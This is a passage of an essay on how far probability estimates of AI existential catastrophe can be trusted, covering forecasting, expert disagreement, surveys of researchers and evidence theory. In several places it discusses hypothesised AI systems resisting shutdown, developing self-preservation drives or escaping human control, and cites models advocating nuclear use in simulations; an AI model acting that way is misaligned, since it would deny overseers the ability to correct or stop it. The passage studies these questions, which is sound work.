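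A test with real questions would need more of them, because real events are often linked, and no real forecaster knows the true probabilities. Exaggeration is also harder to detect at lower probabilities. If a forecaster's minimum estimate were one in a million instead of 1%, detecting it would take about eight million rare-event questions. But a tournament about unusual earthquakes, sudden resignations and bank failures could be used to identify forecasters who habitually say 1% when the true probability is lower, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call overestimates of rare events undetectable.

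They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, giving 0% to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty, so the higher end of one's range seems safer. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, just over 0.5%, which is much closer to the higher figure. She should use the same probability for a bet, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. Similarly, a person who doesn't know which of two urns they are drawing from should average the two chances of red.

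### Probabilities for events that happen only once

Scott Alexander has argued that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability for an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, though some people reject any such probability. Researchers can test people who forecast elections and wars, even though each one is unique in some way. If someone gives 70% to each of a hundred different events and about seventy happen, the number was informative.

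In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 a 34% chance. The forecast reached 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Meanwhile, newspapers carried confident articles arguing that Russia would invade and others arguing that it wouldn't. Readers could learn more from a number that changed with the news than from "possible" or "unlikely", because people understand those words very differently.

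People who refuse to give numerical estimates may also rely on unstated ones. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they think such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts of that risk are unreliable. The question is fair because a claim that a policy raises a risk is itself a forecast.

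These arguments defend giving probabilities, but they don't show that any particular estimate of AI risk is reliable. The forecasters who watched Ukraine had troop movements, government statements and earlier wars to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The announcement shouldn't make anyone more worried about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections gives no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings. According to the 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, their objection doesn't extend to other forecasts, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

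FRI compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found almost no correlation. That would be expected if short-term forecasting skill had nothing to do with judging existential risk, but it could also happen if the skill did carry over, because 38 questions measure it poorly and only a few of them concerned AI. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

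Researchers could also test how far forecasters' skill extends by gradually making the questions more like the one they care about. AIRO's range of disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity, suits this approach. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses. The expert panel makes similar forecasts for cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, and the median expert expects between $25 billion and $31 billion for 2026, depending on the pace of AI progress.

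Forecasters who do well on such questions for several years will have earned more trust in their forecasts of the next larger kind of disaster. They will have earned much less trust in their forecasts of extinction, because criminals who use AI need living victims to pay them, and a forecaster can predict how much money these criminals will make without knowing whether a future AI system would resist human control.

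## How much weight an expert's word carries

Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, so readers often rely on the speaker's standing as an AI expert. But AI experts contradict one another. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. They can't both have judged the evidence well, and most readers know too little about AI to tell who has.

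### Five kinds of evidence about experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether laypeople can ever have good reasons for trusting one expert over a rival. He thinks they sometimes can, and lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of each expert's competence, as shown by degrees and awards, for example
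- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's past record of being right

Laypeople usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but they can see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This is some sign of who knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. In the AI dispute, this test often favours neither side. For example, Joseph Carlsmith and Nate Soares estimated the risk at 5% and 77%, and each responded to the other's objections in detail.

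Credentials don't help much either, because highly distinguished experts disagree. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is "not unreasonable", and LeCun disagrees.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001 an ordinary person could not check a claim that there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to. After enough successes of this kind, laypeople can tell that astronomers know something, without learning any astronomy. Claims about the pace of AI progress also become easy to check after a year or two. The heads of AI companies have recently done fairly well on these, which is a reason to listen to them about what the next models will be able to do, but a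 much weaker reason to believe them about whether those models will kill anyone.

Some philosophers object that applying Goldman's list properly takes expertise too. You may need to know machine learning, for example, to tell whether a researcher has answered an objection or missed its point. This problem is serious when you judge arguments but less so when you check track records, because anyone can compare a predicted test score with the actual one.

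Goldman also separates a strong and a weak sense of "expert". Experts in the strong sense know many truths about the main questions in their field, while experts in the weak sense need only know the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Some people certainly know the arguments about AI catastrophe thoroughly. But they give such different answers that many must be wrong, so knowing the arguments doesn't make someone a reliable guide to the answer.

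### When to trust an expert's intuition

Much of what experts say about AI risk rests on intuition rather than calculation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that it often fails, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition is often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

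"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen and they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The experts whose long-term political forecasts Philip Tetlock studied met neither condition, and they did no better than people who read newspapers.

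A researcher who trains AI models gets quick feedback on part of her work. She changes something, sees within days whether the model improved, and after years of this has a good sense of what will work. She can't practice predicting catastrophes this way. She has never seen a superintelligence resist control, so she can't have learned the signs that one is about to.

Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors may be skilled with records of unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals and their listeners both find it hard to notice where that skill ends, and an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. So although Evan Hubinger's "earnestly" is good evidence that he means what he says, it is hardly any evidence that he is right.

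Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. With AI, a warning might instead prevent the harm it predicts. If companies respond by taking precautions and nothing happens, nobody will know whether the warning was right.

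The two conditions concern intuition, so an expert who fails them may still have a sound argument. The physicists who examined whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had no experience of such an event, but they had measurements and the laws of physics. The conditions apply equally to people who feel sure that nothing terrible will happen; LeCun, for example, has had no more feedback about superintelligence than Hinton has.

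Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further than Kahneman and Klein. He argues that under uncertainty experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the nurses. It is more plausible for questions about existential risk from AI, where nobody has had the chance to learn from mistakes.

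### Four kinds of knowledge

A claim like Hubinger's covers several fields, and few people know more than one or two of them. The table shows what knowledge each part of the claim requires and which of the people already quoted have it.

| Part of the claim | Knowledge needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will far surpass people and pursue goals its makers did not intend | Machine learning | Hubinger, Hinton, LeCun, Jacob Coxon, Eric Xing |
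| It could kill people on a vast scale | Biology and weapons | Xing, who also trained as a biologist, and Michael Vermeer of RAND |
| Governments, companies and armies would fail to stop it | How institutions behave in a crisis | Hardly any of the best-known speakers |
| The chance of all this is more than 10% | Forecasting | Superforecasters |

In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained, in Talking Points Memo's summary, that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they imagine the extinction event will come from. The table largely supports him. The third row matters especially because it corresponds to Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which Carlsmith and Soares strongly disagreed. Researchers can work on neural networks for their whole career without learning anything about how states respond to a disaster.

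Marcus describes what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His examples include Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted high doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. According to Ballantyne, as quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not have the promised effects, and Pauling responded by accusing the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

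Like Pauling, Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and he is partly outside his field when he talks about extinction. But the comparison is unfair to Hinton in one respect. Medicine already had specialists in Pauling's question, and they could run trials. Nobody specialises in everything an AI catastrophe would involve, so anyone who gives an overall answer has to go outside their own field for part of it.

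Experts who dismiss the danger may also be speaking outside their field. Suppose an AI researcher estimates a 10% risk of extinction by giving superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. A reader might trust her first number but prefer a biologist's 2% for the second, which lowers the total to 1%. That would be sensible if the biologist had considered an opponent that can plan, persuade people and run many laboratories at once. If he had considered only how hard it is for human criminals to make a pathogen, he too would be making an estimate outside his expertise.

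People also disagree about where the boundaries of expertise are. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, says that most AI researchers specialise in one branch of the subject and are no more automatically experts on AI safety than software developers are on computer security. By that standard LeCun is the trespasser. Someone who doubts that the study of superintelligence has produced any real knowledge would disagree. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, a question with no accepted answer for AI risk. It is usually more useful to ask what a speaker has studied than to call him a trespasser.

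### What famous warnings convey

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives a fairly weak conclusion, without evidence or inside information. Someone who put the risk at 0.5% could sign it sincerely, since a 0.5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of over 40 million lives.

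The statement impressed people because so many prominent researchers signed it. Goldman shows why the number of signatures may matter less than it seems. Let H be the claim that the danger is serious, and let X and Y be the signatures of two experts. The strength of the two signatures as evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

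The first factor on the right is the weight of the first signature, and the second is the weight the other signature adds. If the second expert is equally likely to sign after the first whether H is true or false, the second factor is 1 and the second signature adds nothing.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a danger is serious and thinks an expert is twice as likely to sign a warning about it if it is. One signature then moves the odds to 2 to 1, and ten independent signatures would move them to 1,024 to 1. If the other nine experts sign whatever the first one signs, the odds stay at 2 to 1. If each of the nine is instead 90% likely to join the earlier signatories when the danger is serious and 75% likely when it isn't, each of their signatures multiplies the odds by 1.2, and all ten signatures bring the odds to about 10 to 1.

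The signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk probably relied partly on other people's arguments and partly on their own judgment. Many had read the same few authors, but Hinton and Bengio also had decades of their own research to draw on. The statement refutes the claim that no serious scientist is worried, but it doesn't show how many equally qualified people would have refused to sign.

Hinton's full remark about 10% is more informative than the number alone, because he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. If he means both, he is saying that he can't rule out a risk of that size, and he might well say the same of 3% or 30%. It is worth knowing that he can't rule it out, since he understands neural networks as well as anyone. But people who quote only the number use his authority to support an estimate he said nobody knows how to make.

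According to Harici (2026), Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text before its developers adapt it for use. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon resigned because he thinks Anthropic and its competitors are not developing AI responsibly.

Goldman compares a layperson judging experts to a juror judging eyewitnesses, who can ask whether a witness was at the scene and could see clearly. Coxon was there, so he is a good witness to what his colleagues believe and how the two companies behave. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, has confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. But Coxon could not observe at work whether they are right. His warning, quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), combines what he saw with a conclusion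 about where it leads.

Marcus makes a similar distinction. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds him a plausible firsthand source on how people at the two companies think. A Fortune reporter's complaint that Coxon doesn't tell the public what to do may be a fair criticism of his post, but it is irrelevant to whether his account is accurate.

LeCun's estimate of below 1% is also a conclusion. He knows neural networks as well as Hinton does, so his argument that particular methods won't lead to superintelligence deserves a careful hearing. But his estimate depends on much more than that, including biology, weapons and governments, where he has no special knowledge. A reader who won't accept Hinton's 10% on his word alone has no reason to accept LeCun's estimate that way either.

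### A survey of what AI experts know and believe

Field tried to find out why experts disagree by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents said how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field based the statements on common objections that the language model Claude extracted from 42 interviews with AI researchers.

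The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

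But the clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a danger is usually exaggerated but still deserves attention.

Field's most quoted finding is about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more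 capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from ignorance of the research rather than disagreement with it. This is possible, since someone who has never heard the argument that a system might resist shutdown so it can finish its task may think an off switch removes the danger.

The evidence would fit just as well if people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary. People who can define "ascendant" and "trine" are surely more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that sceptics would believe in it if they learned the terms. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a critic could equally say that concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

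The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A handful of safety researchers could produce much of that correlation. For example, a group of 100 respondents might include 21 who know the term and 43 who call the risks overstated. If eight of the 100 are safety researchers who all know the term and disagree that the risks are overstated, the correlation across the group would be about −0.15 even if knowing the term made no difference to the answers of the other 92.

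Field's survey included about ten safety researchers at most, and they were far from typical. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Every average he reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven answered the questions behind those averages. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

He also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts. One was about the difficulty of alignment, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Respondents' views barely changed whichever text they read. This is some evidence against ignorance being the main cause of scepticism, because if it were, a good explanation should have changed some minds. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87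 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Bias on every side

The people who worry most about AI often know one another. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety has become a community that sustains its own beliefs through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Carlsmith, for example, suspected that his worried friends and colleagues had raised his own estimate of the risk. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for laypeople to detect, because asking more experts in that field won't reveal it. He adds that researchers may exaggerate their evidence when they compete for money.

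A defender can answer that every field attracts people who think its subject matters. Volcanologists probably worry about eruptions more than most of us do, and it would be foolish to ignore them for that reason. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because volcanologists can check their predictions against actual eruptions. Insularity makes agreement within the community count for less, as with the signatures, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong.

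Others suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be "a marketing strategy, at least in part". Harford observes that people often make predictions to get attention, and AI companies now get plenty of it. Talking Points Memo reports that many left-leaning critics dismissed the September warnings as an attempt to scare people. Its writer thought this might be true, but distrusted the response because it fits so neatly with what such critics already believe. Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings, because Coxon had just given up his job, and a company that calls its product deadly invites governments to restrict it.

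Companies also have an obvious interest in reassuring the public, since frightened voters might demand limits on what they can build. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he put the risk below 1% in 2023. Hinton left Google that year and could then speak without having an employer to protect, though he also cited his age as a reason for leaving. Véliz suggests that some executives may underestimate the risk because their fortunes and bunkers make them feel safer than they are.

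Funding can greatly affect published conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a reader who knew only who had paid for a report would still be right to trust favourable conclusions less if a drug company had paid.

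A reader can trust a warning less without believing the opposite. Suppose a company would warn of extinction 95% of the time if the danger were real, and 90% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity. A reader who put the risk at 10% before the warning should raise that to about 10.5%. The company's motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 10%, let alone to conclude that the danger is invented.

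A motive matters even less when the speaker gives an argument that others can check. If a lobbyist had written Carlsmith's six premises, the product of the probabilities would be the same, and readers could still test each premise. Hanania's essay on AI risk carries a notice from a sponsor that is hiring software engineers for AI work, but this doesn't change the survey results he reports, which anyone can look up. A motive does give readers a reason to look for what an interested author might have left out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasters' methods and say explicitly that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead.

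### What disagreement allows a layperson to conclude

Hanania, following the economist Scott Sumner, asks what non-experts should do when experts' estimates differ so widely. He cites a set of answers from 2022, taken from Sumner, in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The answers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many fell between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. Hanania thinks outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but he finds no agreement here.

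Véliz compares nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 with the superforecasters, who gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The outcomes and deadlines differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightyfold gap. She draws the stronger conclusion that the predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless", and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them. Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she would have no grounds for saying if we were completely clueless.

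Disagreement among experts gives a layperson good reason to distrust extreme confidence. If the available evidence settled the matter, the people who have studied it would mostly agree by now, as they do about asteroids. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and LeCun's of near zero might each turn out to be justified, but the speaker's word alone is not enough reason to accept either. The disagreement also isn't reassuring, because it doesn't show that AI is safe.

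Bengio, one of the most worried prominent researchers, accepts that nobody has "a crystal ball". According to openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that researchers disagree about which scenarios to expect, and that governments should therefore invest in reducing that uncertainty as well as in avoiding the worst outcomes.

An average of expert estimates depends on whom a layperson counts and how independent those people are, and a layperson can't work out either from the disagreement alone. If LeCun says 1% and Yampolskiy says 99%, the average is 50%, a figure neither accepts. Adding two more people who say 1% lowers it to 25.5%, even if they only repeat what LeCun told them.

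## Ways to state ignorance other than a single probability

The same probability can rest on strong evidence or on almost none. Someone can arrive at an estimate of 50% by tossing a fair coin a thousand times, or by averaging two experts who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 99%. The coin tosses are excellent grounds for the estimate, while two experts who contradict each other provide hardly any.

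The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as a difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. Balance is how strongly the evidence favours one answer over another, and weight is how much evidence there is. With a coin that nobody has tossed, the evidence is balanced only because there is none. The economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but adds weight either way. A P(doom) reflects the balance of the evidence but doesn't show how much evidence there is.

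### A die with three hidden faces

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. If someone asks how sure you can be of rolling a star, you would answer 1/6, because only one face certainly has one. If they ask how likely a star is, you might answer 1/3, because one in three of the faces you have seen has a star. If they ask how high the chance of a star could be, you would answer 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars too.

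In evidence theory, the first answer is called Belief and the last is called Plausibility. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If you looked at every face of the die, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

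Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly like not knowing what is on a die's faces, rather than not knowing how it will land. He mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That is a measured frequency, but experts still don't know how real crises will develop or how far leaders would defer to a model's advice.

To record such ignorance, an expert divides a total of 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For a star on the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone:

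p = C / (C + N)

Two people who both say 25% may therefore mean very different things. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] because she thinks she knows all she needs to know and the evidence is three to one against catastrophe. Another might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] because he sees the same ratio but thinks there is almost no evidence. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for her and 0.997 for him. Lohn suspects that others who say 25% mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which is a statement of Belief.

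He applies this to the forecasters whose estimates of existential catastrophe, 0.1% and 25%, differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would have the same Belief in catastrophe and would disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the forecasters thought this. Judging by the reasons they gave, he expects that the concerned group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N, but nobody can tell this from the two probabilities.

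### Turning ignorance into a probability

Lohn's formula assumes that what experts don't know would divide in the same proportion as what they do know. That is fairly sensible for the die, where the hidden faces may resemble the visible ones, but it fails when all the evidence is on one side. Suppose you have seen only one face, and it has a star. Your triplet is [1/6, 0, 5/6], and the formula gives a star a probability of 100%. Lohn uses a similar triplet, [0.15, 0, 0.85], for an expert who has some reason to expect catastrophe and none to rule it out. The formula turns that expert's 15% Belief into a probability of 100%.

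An alternative is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. The expert's probability is then 0.15 + 0.85/2, or 0.575, which is not absurd. The same method gives about 25% for the sceptics and about 50% for the concerned group, which reduces their disagreement from 250-fold to twofold even though neither group's triplet has changed.

Splitting the ignorance evenly has a well-known weakness, since the result depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the expert separates "AI never becomes powerful" from "AI becomes powerful but stays under control", there are three outcomes, and adding an equal share of the ignorance puts catastrophe at 0.15 + 0.85/3, or about 43%. Someone completely ignorant would put P(doom) at 50% with two outcomes and 33% with three.

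So a triplet does not determine a probability. Getting one requires an assumption about the unknown part, and in a case like [0.15, 0, 0.85] that assumption affects the result far more than the evidence does. This supports Lohn's complaint that a single probability leaves out a great deal, but it also means his formula can't recover what a forecaster had in mind.

### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining different people's reports. Lohn introduces them with an example of two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Mrs Peacock's accusation gives an 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, since an unreliable witness may still be right.

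If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Multiplying gives a 60% chance that both are reliable, a 20% chance that only Mrs Peacock is, 15% that only Miss Scarlett is, and 5% that neither is. Dempster's rule removes the impossible 60% and scales up the rest to total 100%, so Belief is 50% for Mustard and 37.5% for Plum, with 12.5% ignorance. A rule from the computer scientist Ronald Yager instead adds the 60% to the 5% ignorance, so Belief is 20% for Mustard and 15% for Plum, with 65% ignorance.

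For two AI experts with triplets [C₁, N₁, I₁] and [C₂, N₂, I₂], the conflict between them is

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

and Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of

C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

Yager's rule leaves out the division and adds K to the ignorance. Lohn tries both rules on two imaginary experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the conflict K is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. Their agreement is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, on no catastrophe. Yager's rule therefore gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 and 0.68 by their sum, 0.71, and gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The table compares this with two other readings of the same 15% and 20%.

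| What the rest of each expert's total represents | Dempster: Belief and Plausibility | Yager: Belief and Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 and 1 | 0.32 and 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 and 0.042 | 0.03 and 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts whom the analyst considers 30% reliable | 0.078 and 0.58 | 0.076 and 0.59 |

If two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 4% if they meant the remaining 85% and 80% as belief that there will be no catastrophe, or 32% if they meant the remainder as ignorance. The 4% is lower than either estimate because, without ignorance, Dempster's rule works like ordinary probability for two people who started at even odds and then found independent evidence. Any estimate below 50% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started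 at 1%, and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the evidence would favour catastrophe, and ordinary probability would put the combined estimate at about 81%.

Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose ten experts each have the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Either rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. That might be right if each expert had made a different discovery, but if all ten had read the same essay, Belief should stay at 15%. AI experts are usually closer to the second case, since they read the same authors and often know one another.

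Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With two experts, this means multiplying their corresponding entries, taking the square root of each product and rescaling so that the triplet adds up to 1. The two experts with 30% reliability then have a combined triplet of [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their separate triplets. This method is much more sensible for AI, but a zero from either expert makes the combined entry zero. If one expert sees no evidence for catastrophe, the combined Belief is zero whatever the other has found.

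### Zadeh's paradox and Pearl's criticism

Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can have paradoxical results. In the best-known case, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out, even though both thought it very unlikely.

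The same thing could happen with two optimists about AI. One is 99% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to be dangerous, and the other is 99% sure that powerful AI will stay under control. Each gives catastrophe the remaining 1%. Combining their views with Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a probability of 100%. If someone first merged the two kinds of survival into one outcome, the rule would give a risk of about 0.01%.

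Defenders reply that the inputs are at fault, because each optimist ruled out the other's view entirely. This is largely right. If each assigns 1% to ignorance and lowers the 99% to 98%, the combined Belief in catastrophe drops from 100% to 1.5%. But a rule this sensitive to the difference between 0% and 1% is a poor choice for experts who could hardly say which they meant.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, has a more basic objection. He argues that Belief measures how probable it is that the evidence proves a claim, but a person who has to act needs to know how probable the claim is. Suppose a $2 ticket pays $10 if the die lands on a star. You can calculate from Belief that the ticket is worth at least $1.67, and from Plausibility that it is worth at most $6.67. To decide whether to buy it, you still have to judge what is on the hidden faces.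 Lohn quotes Pearl's remark in a 1990 paper that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl went on to say there that the methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness.

Lohn himself says that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claims. A triplet is also harder to check than a probability, since someone who reports [0, 0, 1] can never be wrong.

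Most of these objections don't apply to his practical advice, because it doesn't depend on the rules. He wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert could answer both questions in words, and the answers would help distinguish an informed 25% from a guess.

### A range instead of a number

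Another approach is to use a set of ordinary probabilities instead of just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have a precise one. If some members put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, others at 25% and the rest somewhere between, the person's credence is the whole set, usually abbreviated to its range. Each member updates on new evidence in the normal way. The members would all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but their estimates for a coin of unknown bias might range from 0% to 100%.

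The usual defence of imprecise probabilities is that evidence sometimes doesn't fix a number. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) illustrates this with an example, though it goes on to argue that probabilities should be precise. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and a better brain or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin. Defenders of imprecision such as James Joyce and Isaac Levi conclude that a precise credence would be a mistake here. Our evidence about superintelligence is arguably more like our evidence about the bag than our evidence about a coin toss.

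Ranges can also explain choices that no single probability can. Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they consider red more likely than blue, and the second suggests the reverse. With imprecise credences, red has a probability of one third and blue has a range from zero to two thirds, and people make both choices because they prefer bets whose chances they know.

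A defender of precise credences can answer that the weight of evidence behind a single probability already shows in how much new evidence would change it. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely. After one toss that lands heads, her credence in heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. If she had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more would raise it only to 50.5%. This answer works well if we know how she would update, but a newspaper that prints only her 50% leaves that information out.

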